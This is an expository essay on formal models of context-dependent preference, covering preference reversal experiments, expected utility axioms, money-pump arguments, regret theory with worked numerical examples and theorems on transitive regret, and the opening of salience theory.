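# Formal models of context-dependent preference, and whether the agents they describe are coherent

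## Preference reversals and the axioms they break

A preference reversal happens when a person ranks two options one way under one procedure or setting and the opposite way under another. It is the best-known sign of context-dependent preference, in which a person's preference between two options varies with what the options are compared with, what else is on offer, or how someone presents the choice. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, each option has one value for a given person, so any honest way of asking should produce the same ranking. Since the early 1980s, economists and mathematicians have written exact models of people who depart from this theory, usually by dropping or weakening one of its axioms and keeping the rest. An old worry is that the people these models describe would be easy to cheat. Some people argue from the same worry that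 an advanced AI system would not leave itself open to cheating, and so would end up maximizing expected utility.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, produced the effect on purpose. The two psychologists had noticed in earlier work that people's choices between gambles mostly followed the probabilities, while the prices people put on gambles mostly followed the sums of money. So it ought to be possible, they reasoned, to build a pair of bets such that people would choose one and put the higher price on the other. One of their pairs looked like this:

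- the P-bet (P for probability): a 0.99 chance of winning $4 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1
- the $-bet: a 0.33 chance of winning $16 and a 0.67 chance of losing $2

On average the P-bet pays $3.95 and the $-bet $3.94, so there is nothing to choose between them on that score.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates went through pairs of this kind and picked the bet they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time. For each bet, they imagined owning a ticket to play it and named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. Nobody actually gambled. The choices split about evenly between the two kinds of bet, but the $-bet got the higher price 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) reversed at every opportunity, meaning that for every pair in which they had picked the P-bet, they later put the higher price on the $-bet.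 The opposite mistake, picking the $-bet and then pricing the P-bet higher, was rare, and 144 students (83%) never made it. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals, because students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had picked, and the ratings were as high for choices they later contradicted as for choices they stuck to.

The second experiment asked for buying prices instead of selling prices. The third was much more careful. The experimenter saw 14 subjects individually, and they played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They made every choice and set every price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and only the last answer counted. To get honest prices, the experimenter drew a random counteroffer for each bet. If it matched or beat the subject's price, the subject sold the bet for the counteroffer; otherwise the subject played the bet. Under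 that rule, a subject who overstated a price risked missing a good sale, and one who understated it risked selling for too little.

| Experiment | Subjects analysed | Price | Stakes | P-bet choices contradicted by the prices | $-bet choices contradicted by the prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 173 | selling | imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| II | 66 | buying | imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| III | 14 | selling | real | 56% | 11% |

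Reversals were more common with selling prices, where expected utility theory rules them out, than with buying prices, where it can allow them. A buyer pays the price out of whatever the bet brings in, which changes the sums whose utilities matter, and a suitably curved utility function can then produce a reversal. The weaker result for buying prices therefore supports the theory less than it seems to.

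Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain the reversals, using a model in which everyone has one true preference across both tasks but makes errors at different rates when choosing and pricing. Let *p* be the probability that a subject truly prefers the P-bet. To fit the data, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to equal 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in the three experiments, but it cannot exceed 0.25. Even at the closest possible value, *p* = 0.5, the model requires the two kinds of reversal to be equally frequent, whereas in the first experiment one kind made up 42.5% of all responses and the other 3.1%. Noise remains a candidate explanation, though. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that people with perfectly stable preferences can look more cautious when choosing than when pricing if their errors in the two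 tasks differ in size.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." They controlled for explanations that would have made the reversals consistent with preference theory, such as low stakes, confusion and indifference. Some subjects received a flat fee, while others played one of their decisions for real money. The reversals persisted, and they were no rarer among subjects with money at stake. Grether and Plott found this more troubling than the psychologists had. They wrote that, taken at face value, the data suggest that no optimization principle of any sort lies behind even the simplest human choices.

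### The axioms

Expected utility theory, the theory challenged here, requires a few definitions. A state is one way the world may turn out, such as rain or no rain. An act is an option described by its payoff in each state. For example, walking without an umbrella means a soaking if it rains and a comfortable walk if it doesn't. A lottery lists only the payoffs and their probabilities, without the states. "Ten dollars if this fair coin lands heads" and "ten dollars if it lands tails" are two acts but the same lottery, since each pays ten dollars with probability one half. In expected utility theory only the lottery matters, while some rival theories also take into account which states the money arrives in.

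The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the theory with three holidays. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Expected utility theory puts four conditions on her preferences:

- Completeness: of any two options she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Asked about Cardiff and Bangkok, she can name a favourite or call it a tie.
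- Transitivity: if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C. Liking Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam, she also likes Cardiff better than Amsterdam.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. A 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam might be just as good to her as a certain trip to Bangkok.
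- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Since she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she prefers a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

Continuity is what turns a ranking into a measurement. Give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, and her indifference fixes Bangkok at 3/4. In general the expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability:

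EU(L) = Σ p(o) · u(o)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a function *u* such that she ranks lotteries by this sum. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale. Ten years later Leonard Savage proved a counterpart for acts, in which both the probabilities and the utilities are derived from the person's preferences. In place of independence, Savage used the "sure-thing principle", which holds that when two acts have the same outcome in some state, that state should not affect the choice between them.

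Independence is the axiom with the most famous counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. Put a hundred numbered tickets in a hat. The safe option pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes out. The risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the safe option. Now change tickets 35 to 100 so that they pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people switch to the risky one. Set u($0) = 0. The first choice then requires

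u($2,400) > 0.33 · u($2,500) + 0.66 · u($2,400), that is, 0.34 · u($2,400) > 0.33 · u($2,500),

and the second choice requires 0.33 · u($2,500) > 0.34 · u($2,400). No utility function can do both. Yet the people who choose this way have an intelligible reason: in the first choice, ticket 1 means walking away with nothing when $2,400 was there for the taking.

If the prices Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects gave and the choices they made both express preferences, those preferences violate transitivity. Otherwise, there is no single ranking to which the axioms can apply.

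### What a representation theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a representation theorem, meaning a proof that preferences satisfy certain axioms exactly when a certain formula describes them. One clear violation of an axiom therefore rules out the formula for that person, even if it fits their other preferences well. A theorist can also weaken an axiom and look for the formula that matches the weaker set. Several models of context-dependent preference have exact axiomatic characterizations found this way.

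These theorems show that an agent can be represented as having certain beliefs and desires, not that it actually has them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, though it isn't one. In their other example, Sherlock Holmes, an expected-utility maximizer, takes a blow to the head and wakes up with Moriarty's beliefs and desires, but his dispositions to act don't change. He now wants Irene Adler in peril but continues to protect her. Because a representation theorem uses only his preferences, understood as dispositions to act, it still assigns him the beliefs and desires he had before the blow.

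*Notes to Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concedes that the derived probabilities and utilities may not match anything in the agent's mind, and that another formula might fit the same preferences and match the agent's psychology better. It still maintains that when preferences obey the axioms, the best explanation is usually that the agent has those beliefs and desires. That seems fair for an agent who obeys the axioms, but it doesn't help much with the undergraduates in Oregon, whose answers no single utility function fits.

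A theorem of this kind shows what follows if people obey the axioms, not that they should obey them. Meacham and Weisberg argue that attempts to derive that "should" from the mathematics rely on doubtful psychological claims of the same sort. A defender of expected utility needs another reason why breaking an axiom is a mistake, and the traditional reason is that it costs money.

### From a reversal to a cycle

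A transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic kept of one interview from the third experiment has real numbers in it. The subject, a male college student, had considered these two bets:

- the $-bet: an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance of losing 150
- the P-bet: a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1/36 chance of losing 100

He chose the P-bet all three times. His final selling prices were 550 points for the $-bet and 400 for the P-bet.

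Now put a sure sum between the two prices, say 475 points. Someone who values the $-bet at 550 should prefer it to 475. He should also prefer 475 to the P-bet, which he values at only 400. And he has said, three times over, that he prefers the P-bet to the $-bet. Writing ≻ for "is preferred to":

$-bet ≻ 475 points ≻ P-bet ≻ $-bet

This is a cycle, and transitivity forbids it. Any sum between 400 and 550 would serve as well.

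But nobody asked the student to choose between the $-bet and 475 points. His choice is inferred from the price he named, which works only if pricing and choosing draw on the same preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought they did not. On their account, a person pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts downward for the odds and the possible loss, but doesn't adjust far enough. The P-bet needs hardly any adjustment, while the $-bet needs a lot, so the $-bet's price comes out too high. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point. If this is right, the student might well have chosen 475 points over the $-bet if asked. His preferences would then contain no cycle, and the reversal would come from the change in procedure.

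Their second experiment somewhat supports this reading. Across its 49 pairs, the gap between the two possible losses correlated strongly with how many people chose the P-bet (0.82) and had no differential effect on the prices. The ratio between the two possible wins correlated with how many people priced the $-bet higher (0.55) but had almost no correlation with their choices (−0.03). One subject explained that his assessment of the $-bet on its own had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something."

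That remark could also support the opposing view. Regret theory, for example, models every valuation as a comparison and the cycle as a genuine pattern of preference. Experimenters have since worked hard to distinguish preference cycles from the effects of elicitation procedures and from noise.

### The money pump

In the interview, Lichtenstein tried to persuade the student that his answers were irrational, and he told her she could try. She reasoned that since he valued the $-bet at 550 points, he should be willing to buy it from her for 550. He agreed. Since he preferred the P-bet, he should also be willing to swap the $-bet for it. He agreed again, though by then he had noticed that he was losing money. Finally, she offered to be generous and buy the P-bet from him for 401 points, one more than his own price. "Well certainly," he said. She then had both bets back, plus 149 of his points,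 and could repeat the trades.

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. The textbook form needs only three swaps. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with a job candidate in 1955 and a corrupt dean. The candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C because in each case the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay. But she prefers C to A because the difference in pay between them is large. The dean lets her exchange A for C for $20, then C for B for another $20, and then B for A for a third $20. She again holds contract A but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the offers.

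The argument assumes that someone who strictly prefers one thing to another will pay at least a tiny sum to get it, which is hard to deny. It also assumes that she decides on each offer without considering later ones. Gustafsson sets a stricter standard for money-pump arguments, requiring that the agent end up paying even though she knew the whole series of offers in advance. The simple pump fails that standard because an agent who foresees the third offer has reason to refuse the second. Gustafsson constructs other pumps to exploit agents who look ahead.

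Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of their 14 subjects. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything, saying their answers reflected their true feelings about the bets. The student in the transcript granted that his pattern of answers "ain't so good", but could not find an answer he was willing to give up. He thought that cutting his price for the $-bet to 399 would misstate what it was worth to him, and that he would not be any happier playing it. The experimenters declined to call such people irrational, because rough methods of pricing save effort and do little harm in a world not designed to exploit them.

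### Three meanings of "consistent"

Much of the disagreement about agents like these comes from using one word for three claims.

Consistency is a weak requirement if it means only that an agent's choices fit a stated formula. Suppose a gambler always chooses the bet with the better chance of winning and always sets his selling price at half the top prize. These two rules predict everything he does. Offered the student's two bets, he chooses the P-bet but asks 200 points for it and 800 for the $-bet, so Lichtenstein could take 600 points from him on every cycle of trades.

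The claim may instead be that nobody can exploit the agent. Whether this is true depends on how the agent handles a series of offers as well as on what it prefers. The job candidate's preferences are cyclic, but if she foresees the dean's third offer, she can accept contract C and stop there, without having paid for anything she could have kept for free.

The strongest claim is that the agent's choices maximize expected utility over outcomes. Whether this is true depends largely on what counts as an outcome. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, which might include much more than points. No utility function over points won and lost yields both the student's prices and his choice, but a utility function that does may well exist if an outcome can also include the fact that he passed up a near-certain win to get it.

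## Regret theory

Regret theory models people who judge a payoff partly by what they would have got had they chosen differently. David Bell published it in 1982 in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, and the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published it independently the same year. Bell suspected that expected utility theory appears to fail because money alone doesn't fully describe what a gamble yields. People may also feel regret when they learn that another option would have paid more, and they may accept a lower return to avoid that feeling.

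### Scoring one act against another

Suppose a gambler chooses act X and turns down act Y. A state then comes about in which X pays x and Y would have paid y. Herweg and Müller (2019), in *A Comparison of Regret Theory and Salience Theory for Decisions under Risk*, write M(x, y) for the utility of that whole experience, getting x and missing out on y. Had he chosen the other way round, his utility would have been M(y, x). The net advantage of X over Y in that state is the difference between the two:

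Ψ(x, y) = M(x, y) − M(y, x)

This is the regret function. Swapping x and y flips its sign, so Ψ(x, y) = −Ψ(y, x), a property with the name skew-symmetry, and Ψ(x, x) = 0. To compare the two acts as a whole, the gambler multiplies each state's score by the state's probability and adds up:

X is at least as preferred as Y exactly when Σ p(s) · Ψ(x(s), y(s)) ≥ 0

The agent in regret theory weights each state by its true probability. A state in which both acts have the same outcome contributes nothing to the comparison between them, so the agent obeys Savage's sure-thing principle.

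In the original form of the theory, Loomes and Sugden broke the experience into two parts:

M(x, y) = c(x) + R(c(x) − c(y))

The first part, c(x), is what they called choiceless utility. It is the pleasure of getting x without having chosen anything, as when the money arrives as a gift. The second part adds some rejoicing if x is the better payoff and subtracts some regret if it is the worse one. Putting this into the definition of Ψ gives

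Ψ(x, y) = Q(c(x) − c(y)), where Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d)

If Q is a straight line through zero, the sum over states is a multiple of the difference between the two acts' expected utilities, and the gambler maximizes expected utility. The theory therefore differs from expected utility theory only when Q is curved.

Loomes and Sugden took Q to be convex for gains, so that a gap twice as wide counts more than twice as much. Skew-symmetry makes the curve for losses its mirror image. The usual name for this assumption is regret aversion, and it has a version that doesn't mention Q at all. For any payoffs x > y > z,

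Ψ(x, z) > Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z)

A large gap produces more regret than two smaller gaps that add up to it. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, derive this kind of inequality from convexity. If a gap is split into parts a and b, then because Q is convex and Q(0) = 0, Q(a) is at most the fraction a/(a + b) of Q(a + b), and Q(b) is at most the fraction b/(a + b) of it. Adding the two gives Q(a) + Q(b) ≤ Q(a + b), and the inequality is strict if Q is strictly convex.

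*Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (Loomes and Sugden, 1987) drops the special role of c and Q. It allows any skew-symmetric Ψ that ranks higher payoffs above lower ones, rises with the payoff received and satisfies the inequality above. Two pairs of payoffs with the same gap in choiceless utility can now get different scores, which was impossible in the original form.

### Three acts in a circle

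Take a gambler for whom c(x) = x, so that choiceless utility is simply money, and let Q(d) = d² for gains and −d² for losses. One draw picks one of three equally likely states, and he can hold any of these acts:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 20 |

If he takes A and turns down B, he does worse by 10 in the first state, worse by 10 in the second and better by 20 in the third. Squaring the gaps and keeping their signs, the three comparisons come out like this:

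- A against B: −100 − 100 + 400 = +200
- B against C: −100 + 400 − 100 = +200
- C against A: +400 − 100 − 100 = +200

Weighting by the probabilities divides each sum by three, which doesn't change its sign, so he prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Each of the three acts pays 10, 20 or 30 with probability one third, so an expected-utility maximizer is indifferent among them whatever his utility function. The regret-averse gambler is not indifferent, because he cares about how the payoffs of two acts compare in each state as well as about each act's distribution of payoffs. Economists call this correlation sensitivity.

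Any agent who is regret-averse over these three payoffs has the same cyclic preferences, even if Ψ doesn't square the payoff differences. The +200 is Ψ(30, 10) − Ψ(30, 20) − Ψ(20, 10), or 400 − 100 − 100, and regret aversion is the assumption that this quantity is positive.

### A preference reversal from one formula

The same gambler also produces the reversal that Lichtenstein and Slovic found. Offer him a P-bet that pays 18 in 80% of cases and a $-bet that pays 40 in 30% of cases, with a single draw deciding both, so that the $-bet wins only in states in which the P-bet also wins:

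| Share of cases | P-bet | $-bet |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 | 40 |
| 50% | 18 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |

The $-bet is ahead by 22 in 30% of cases, which scores 0.3 × 22² = 145.2. The P-bet is ahead by 18 in 50% of cases, which scores 0.5 × 18² = 162, so he chooses the P-bet.

Now ask him what each bet is worth, meaning the sure sum s that he finds exactly as good as the bet. For the P-bet, the regrets on the two sides balance when

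0.8 × (18 − s)² = 0.2 × s²

which gives s = 12. For the $-bet they balance when

0.3 × (40 − s)² = 0.7 × s²

which gives s ≈ 15.8. So he chooses the P-bet and puts the higher price on the $-bet. He isn't just misjudging averages in one direction, since the P-bet pays 14.4 on average and the $-bet 12. He prices one below its average and the other above it.

Much of this comes from the cases in which both bets lose. Someone who turns down a sure 14 for the P-bet has a 20% chance of winning nothing and regretting it badly, and an 80% chance of coming out only 4 ahead. If he turns down the $-bet instead, he has no such regret, because when the P-bet pays nothing, the $-bet pays nothing too.

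With 14 as the sum in the middle, his preferences form a cycle:

$-bet ≻ 14 ≻ P-bet ≻ $-bet

The cycle in the preferences of Lichtenstein's student depended on the prices he gave. Regret theory predicts a cycle in direct choices too. A gambler who fits the theory will choose the P-bet over the $-bet, the $-bet over a sure 14, and a sure 14 over the P-bet. Experimenters can therefore use direct choices to test regret theory against the view that reversals come only from a difference between pricing and choosing.

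The result also depends on the single draw. If two separate wheels decide the bets, the $-bet now wins while the P-bet loses in 6% of cases. Squaring that gap of 40 and weighting it by 6% adds 96 to the $-bet's side, so the totals become 212.2 for the $-bet and 181.4 for the P-bet. He then chooses the $-bet as well as pricing it higher, so no reversal occurs.

Allais's example works the same way. If one ticket decides both options, the gambler takes the safe one in the first choice. With money counted in hundreds of dollars, missing $2,400 on ticket 1 scores 0.01 × 24² = 5.76, while the extra $100 on tickets 2 to 34 scores only 0.33 × 1² = 0.33. Tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second, so they don't affect either comparison. He therefore takes the safe option in the second choice too, and doesn't make Allais's switch. But if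 each option in the second choice is decided by a ticket from its own hat, the risky option scores 136.2 and the safe one 131.2, so he does switch.

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan note that people keep closer to expected utility when they see Allais's lotteries in matching columns, and conclude that those people did not use regret theory. This conclusion follows from their version of the theory, which treats the lotteries as independent draws. But in the state-by-state version, matching columns should make the Allais pattern disappear.

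### The case for acting on regret

Loomes and Sugden offered their theory as a description of what people do, but they denied that the people it describes are irrational. Many people feel regret and rejoicing. Someone who knows he will regret missing a prize has a reason to consider that regret when choosing, just as he would consider a headache. Loomes and Sugden found nothing irrational in doing so consistently. They did not claim that everyone ought to feel regret.

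Their answer on transitivity was that choosing A and rejecting B is different from choosing A and rejecting C. In state 1 of the example, the holder of A gets 10 either way, but misses out on 20 in the first case and 30 in the second. Transitivity is compelling if an act has the same value in every comparison, but for someone who feels regret it doesn't. One could go further and count the regret as part of the outcome, and then it's no longer obvious that the three preferences form a cycle.

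Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, count Loomes, Sugden and Bell among those who defend the theory as a guide to good choices, and report that others reject it as a guide because it permits intransitive preferences. Bleichrodt and his colleagues suggest that an adviser who agrees with the critics can still use the theory to estimate how much regret is influencing a client's answers, remove that influence, and base advice on the utilities that remain.

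The comparison with a headache seems right, since it would be odd to ignore a feeling that is coming anyway. But the argument takes the feeling as given, and a person might think that regret over an unlucky draw is a confusion, since the bad outcome didn't make the choice any worse. The argument also depends on how regret grows. If regret were proportional to the gap, Q would be a straight line and the gambler would maximize expected utility. The cycles arise because large gaps hurt disproportionately, which is a psychological claim that could be true of only some people.

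### The axioms

A set of axioms shows more exactly what the theory gives up. Sugden's *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (1993) derives a form of it from axioms close to Savage's, with transitivity dropped and some of the others strengthened. Diecidue and Somasundaram (2017), in *Regret theory*, gave axioms for the original form, with c and Q. Liu (2021), in *Regret theory under fear of the unknown*, restates them for acts with money payoffs over a finite list of states:

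- Completeness: the same as in expected utility theory.
- Strong monotonicity: if one act pays at least as much as another in every state, and more in some state that matters to the agent, the agent strictly prefers it.
- Continuity: a small enough change in payoffs never overturns a strict preference.
- Trade-off consistency: if two different pairs of payoffs offset the same disadvantage elsewhere, one pair can replace the other in any comparison without upsetting an indifference.
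- d-transitivity: if f dominates g, and g is at least as preferred as h, then the agent strictly prefers f to h. The same holds if f is at least as preferred as g, and g dominates h.

One act dominates another if it pays at least as much in every state and more in at least one non-null state. The theorem is that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when it can be represented in the original form by some functions c and Q and some probabilities. Diecidue and Somasundaram conclude that regret theory departs minimally from expected utility, because it relaxes only transitivity.

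d-transitivity is what remains of transitivity. Ordinary transitivity lets an agent chain together any two preferences, while d-transitivity lets him do so only if one of the two is a case of dominance. Raise every payoff of A by 1, to get (11, 21, 31). This act dominates A, and the gambler prefers A to B, so he must prefer the new act to B. He does, by 279 instead of 200. The formula guarantees this in general because Ψ rises with the payoff received, so improving an act can only raise its score against any rival.

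The cycle among A, B and C is consistent with d-transitivity because none of the three dominates another. The condition also does little to protect the gambler over several steps. He will swap A for C, C for B, and then B for (9, 19, 29), which he prefers to B by 119. He then holds an act that pays 1 less than A in every state, which he would never have accepted in a direct swap for A.

Trade-off consistency is easiest to understand from an experiment in which Bleichrodt and colleagues measured c and Q in 82 students from their choices alone. One act paid €200 with probability one third and €100 otherwise. The other paid x with probability one third and €40 otherwise. They found the x that made each student indifferent, where the gain from €200 to x exactly offset the €60 loss in the other state. The median student's x was €390. They then replaced the €200 with this x and found the next one,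 continuing for five steps in all. Each step offsets the same €60 loss, so all the steps must be equal in choiceless utility, whatever the shape of Q. The median student's fifth value was €1,220, so the average step was €204 against a first step of €190, which means that choiceless utility was close to linear in money for that student.

With equal steps in hand, they could measure Q. Call the starting sum and the first two values x₀, x₁ and x₂. One act pays x₀ with probability p and x₁ otherwise, and the other pays x₂ with probability p and x₀ otherwise. The second act is two steps ahead with probability p and one step behind the rest of the time, so indifference means that

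Q(two steps) / Q(one step) = (1 − p) / p

For someone without regret aversion, two steps count twice as much as one, so they are indifferent at p = 1/3. The gambler who squares his gaps is indifferent at p = 1/5, because two steps count four times as much as one. Most of the students' curves bent the way regret aversion requires.

The axiom as Liu words it is too weak to give the form Q(c(x) − c(y)), even combined with the other four. Any continuous, skew-symmetric Ψ that rises with the payoff received satisfies Liu's version, because two pairs of payoffs that offset the same disadvantage have equal Ψ, whether or not Ψ is based on a function c. Such a Ψ also satisfies the other four axioms. Deriving the form requires a stronger condition that also relates the scores for short gaps to the scores for the longer gaps they add up to.

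### Why regret cannot be transitive

Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, proved that a gambler who feels regret cannot avoid cyclic preferences by replacing the simple average of his regrets with some other weighting. This rules out, for example, dwelling on the worst regrets or ignoring the very unlikely ones as a way to avoid cycles.

For two acts X and Y, the list of regret scores with their probabilities is called a regret lottery. Let V be any continuous rule that turns such a list into a single number, where the agent finds X at least as preferred as Y exactly when that number is at least zero. Averaging is one such rule. The theorem is that any preference of this kind that is complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic is an expected utility preference, so an agent who compares payoffs state by state cannot have both regret and transitive preferences.

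A, B and C show why. When the gambler takes A over B, his regret lottery contains three equally likely experiences: 10 instead of 20, 20 instead of 30, and 30 instead of 10. Taking B over C, or C over A, gives the same list in a different order. The rule V depends only on the list, so it must give the same result all three times. If he strictly prefers A to B, he also strictly prefers B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. A transitive agent with complete preferences must therefore be indifferent among the three.

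If V is an average, the rest takes a few lines, which Bikhchandani and Segal (2018), in *Regret in the Small and in the Large*, sketch. Indifference in every such triple means that, for all payoffs,

Ψ(x, z) = Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z)

If we define u(x) as Ψ(x, 0), going from x to y by way of 0 gives Ψ(x, y) = Ψ(x, 0) + Ψ(0, y) = u(x) − u(y), which is expected utility. Regret aversion replaces this equation with a strict inequality. For other rules V the proof is longer, but its first step generalizes the same idea: the agent must be indifferent between acts with the same distribution of payoffs.

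Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, found a fault in that first step. The 2011 paper states it as a proposition about any transitive, continuous, regret-based preference, with no mention of completeness. Chang and Liu gave two preferences that meet the stated conditions but violate its conclusion. In the first, V is −1 for every regret lottery, so no act is at least as preferred as any other, or even as itself, and transitivity holds trivially. In the second, V is minus the average size of the gap between the two acts' payoffs, which is negative unless the acts pay the same. Each act is therefore at least as preferred as itself and nothing else, so the agent neither prefers one of two different acts nor is indifferent between them.

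In their *Errata*, Bikhchandani and Segal concede that the proposition is false without completeness. They say they had meant the main theorem's assumptions to apply to it, and they restate it with all those assumptions included. The main theorem stands because it already assumes completeness and monotonicity, which neither counterexample satisfies; the second agent, for instance, can't rank a sure $30 above a sure $10.

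Chang and Liu did show how much the argument from A, B and C depends on completeness, since it requires the agent to have some view of how A and B compare. An agent with gaps in his preferences can be transitive without maximizing expected utility, though these two agents manage it only by having almost no preferences.

### Small stakes and large ones

Bikhchandani and Segal prove that in the averaging form of the theory, if a regret-averse person's preferences contain one cycle, arbitrarily small changes to any act can produce three acts that also form a cycle. For example, any act, such as a house purchase or a pension, can be altered to pay 10, 20 and 30 in three events with the same tiny probability, in the order of A. Two more versions of the act use the orders of B and C. The three versions pay the same in every other state, so those states cancel, and the original cycle remains.

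Yet Bikhchandani and Segal doubt that people have cycles of this kind when large sums are at stake. They argue that regret aversion is plausible for payoffs of 8, 4 and 0 because the difference between 8 and 0 may be big enough to feel while the two differences of 4 are not. If the payoffs are 8,000, 4,000 and 0, every difference is big enough to feel. For the gambler who squares the differences, the large regret is twice the sum of the two smaller ones in both cases, since 64 is twice 16 + 16 and multiplying the payoffs by 1,000 doesn't change the ratio. They would expect the ratio to fall in real people as the sums grow. They conclude that laboratory cycles over small prizes are poor evidence about insurance or investment.

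They see the Allais pattern differently, because the shock of ending up with nothing is greatest when the safe option was a million. If the pattern appears even over small sums, where the reason for it is weaker, it probably holds over large ones too. With regret, the reason is strongest over small sums, so a pattern found there doesn't support the same inference.

Accommodating their doubt would make regret theory harder to test. To confine the cycles to acts that differ little from each other, the theory has to replace its simple formula, in which the agent averages his regrets, with one of the more complicated rules V.

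### Bets that share no states

The theorem covers agents who match payoffs state by state, but sometimes an agent has no particular payoff to compare with his own. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, imagine a gambler who plays roulette instead of craps, bets on black and sees red come up. He probably regrets not having played craps, and compares his loss with the whole range of what craps might have paid rather than with one roll of dice that he never saw.

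With this second kind of regret, however, a person can have transitive preferences without maximizing expected utility. Bikhchandani and Segal show that this is possible, for example, for anyone whose preferences satisfy betweenness. This condition, which is weaker than independence, requires that if he likes X at least as much as Y, he ranks any random mixture of the two between them. Transitivity also makes the forgone lottery much easier to handle, because he can replace it with the sure sum that he finds exactly as good.

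Regret should also depend on what the person learns afterwards. *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) measures regret as the gap between what a player gets and what the player believes, once the game is over, they would have got by choosing differently. Two people with the same payoffs can then feel different amounts of regret because one of them learned more.

Even without that change, regret can be transitive if the bets are independent. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan compare every payoff of one lottery with every payoff of the other and weight each pair by the product of the two probabilities. They show that the resulting preferences are transitive for one family of curves, with straight lines as the limiting case:

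Q(d) = sinh(d/β), where sinh(d) = (eᵈ − e⁻ᵈ)/2

With β = 1 and u for the utility of a payoff, the weighted sum of these scores is positive exactly when the first lottery has the higher value of

E[eᵘ] / E[e⁻ᵘ]

where E stands for the average over the lottery's payoffs. Each lottery therefore has a score of its own, which doesn't depend on the other lottery, and a ranking by scores can't go in a circle. The curve is convex for gains, so these agents are regret-averse, and with a suitable utility function they choose as people do in Allais's example. In one version the pattern disappears once the agent starts with about $21,000.

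If a single draw decides the outcomes of A, B and C, the same agent's preferences are cyclic again. He prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because his utility equals money and the sinh of a gap of 20 is more than twice the sinh of a gap of 10.

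## Salience theory

In salience theory, a large gap between two payoffs in a state catches a person's attention, and she gives that state more weight than its probability warrants. A large gap also counts heavily in regret theory, but because the gambler minds it more, since he weights every state by its true probability. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer proposed salience theory in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* (2010, published 2012), and they call the person it describes a local thinker.

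### Contrast and attention

The salience function σ(x, y) measures how sharply two payoffs in the same state contrast. It has three properties:

- Ordering: a pair of payoffs is more salient than any narrower pair within its range. So 10 and 30 contrast more than 10 and 20, or 20 and 30.
- Diminishing sensitivity: raising two positive payoffs by the same amount makes them less salient. So 20 and 30 contrast less than 10 and 20.
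- Reflection: turning gains into losses of the same size leaves the order of salience unchanged.

The main example in the paper is

σ(x, y) = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ), with θ > 0

With θ = 0.1, the salience of 10 and 30 is 0.50, that of 10 and 20 is 0.33, and that of 20 and 30 is 0.20. A payoff much larger than θ has a salience close to 1 when the alternative payoff is zero.

The local thinker ranks the states by salience, giving rank 1 to the most salient. She then multiplies each state's probability by δ raised to the power of its rank k(s), and rescales so that the weights add up to one:

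weight of s = p(s) · δ^k(s) / Σ p(r) · δ^k(r)

The parameter δ is above 0 and at most 1. At δ = 1 the weights are the true probabilities and she maximizes expected utility, while a low δ means that she sees little beyond the most salient state. Bordalo and colleagues use δ = 0.7 and θ = 0.1 as reference values, without presenting them as a formal estimate. The denominator is the same for both acts, so she prefers X to Y exactly when

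Σ p(s) · δ^k(s) · [v(x(s)) − v(y(s))] > 0

where v is the value of money to her. Bordalo and colleagues mostly set v(x) = x, so that her attitude to risk comes from attention alone.

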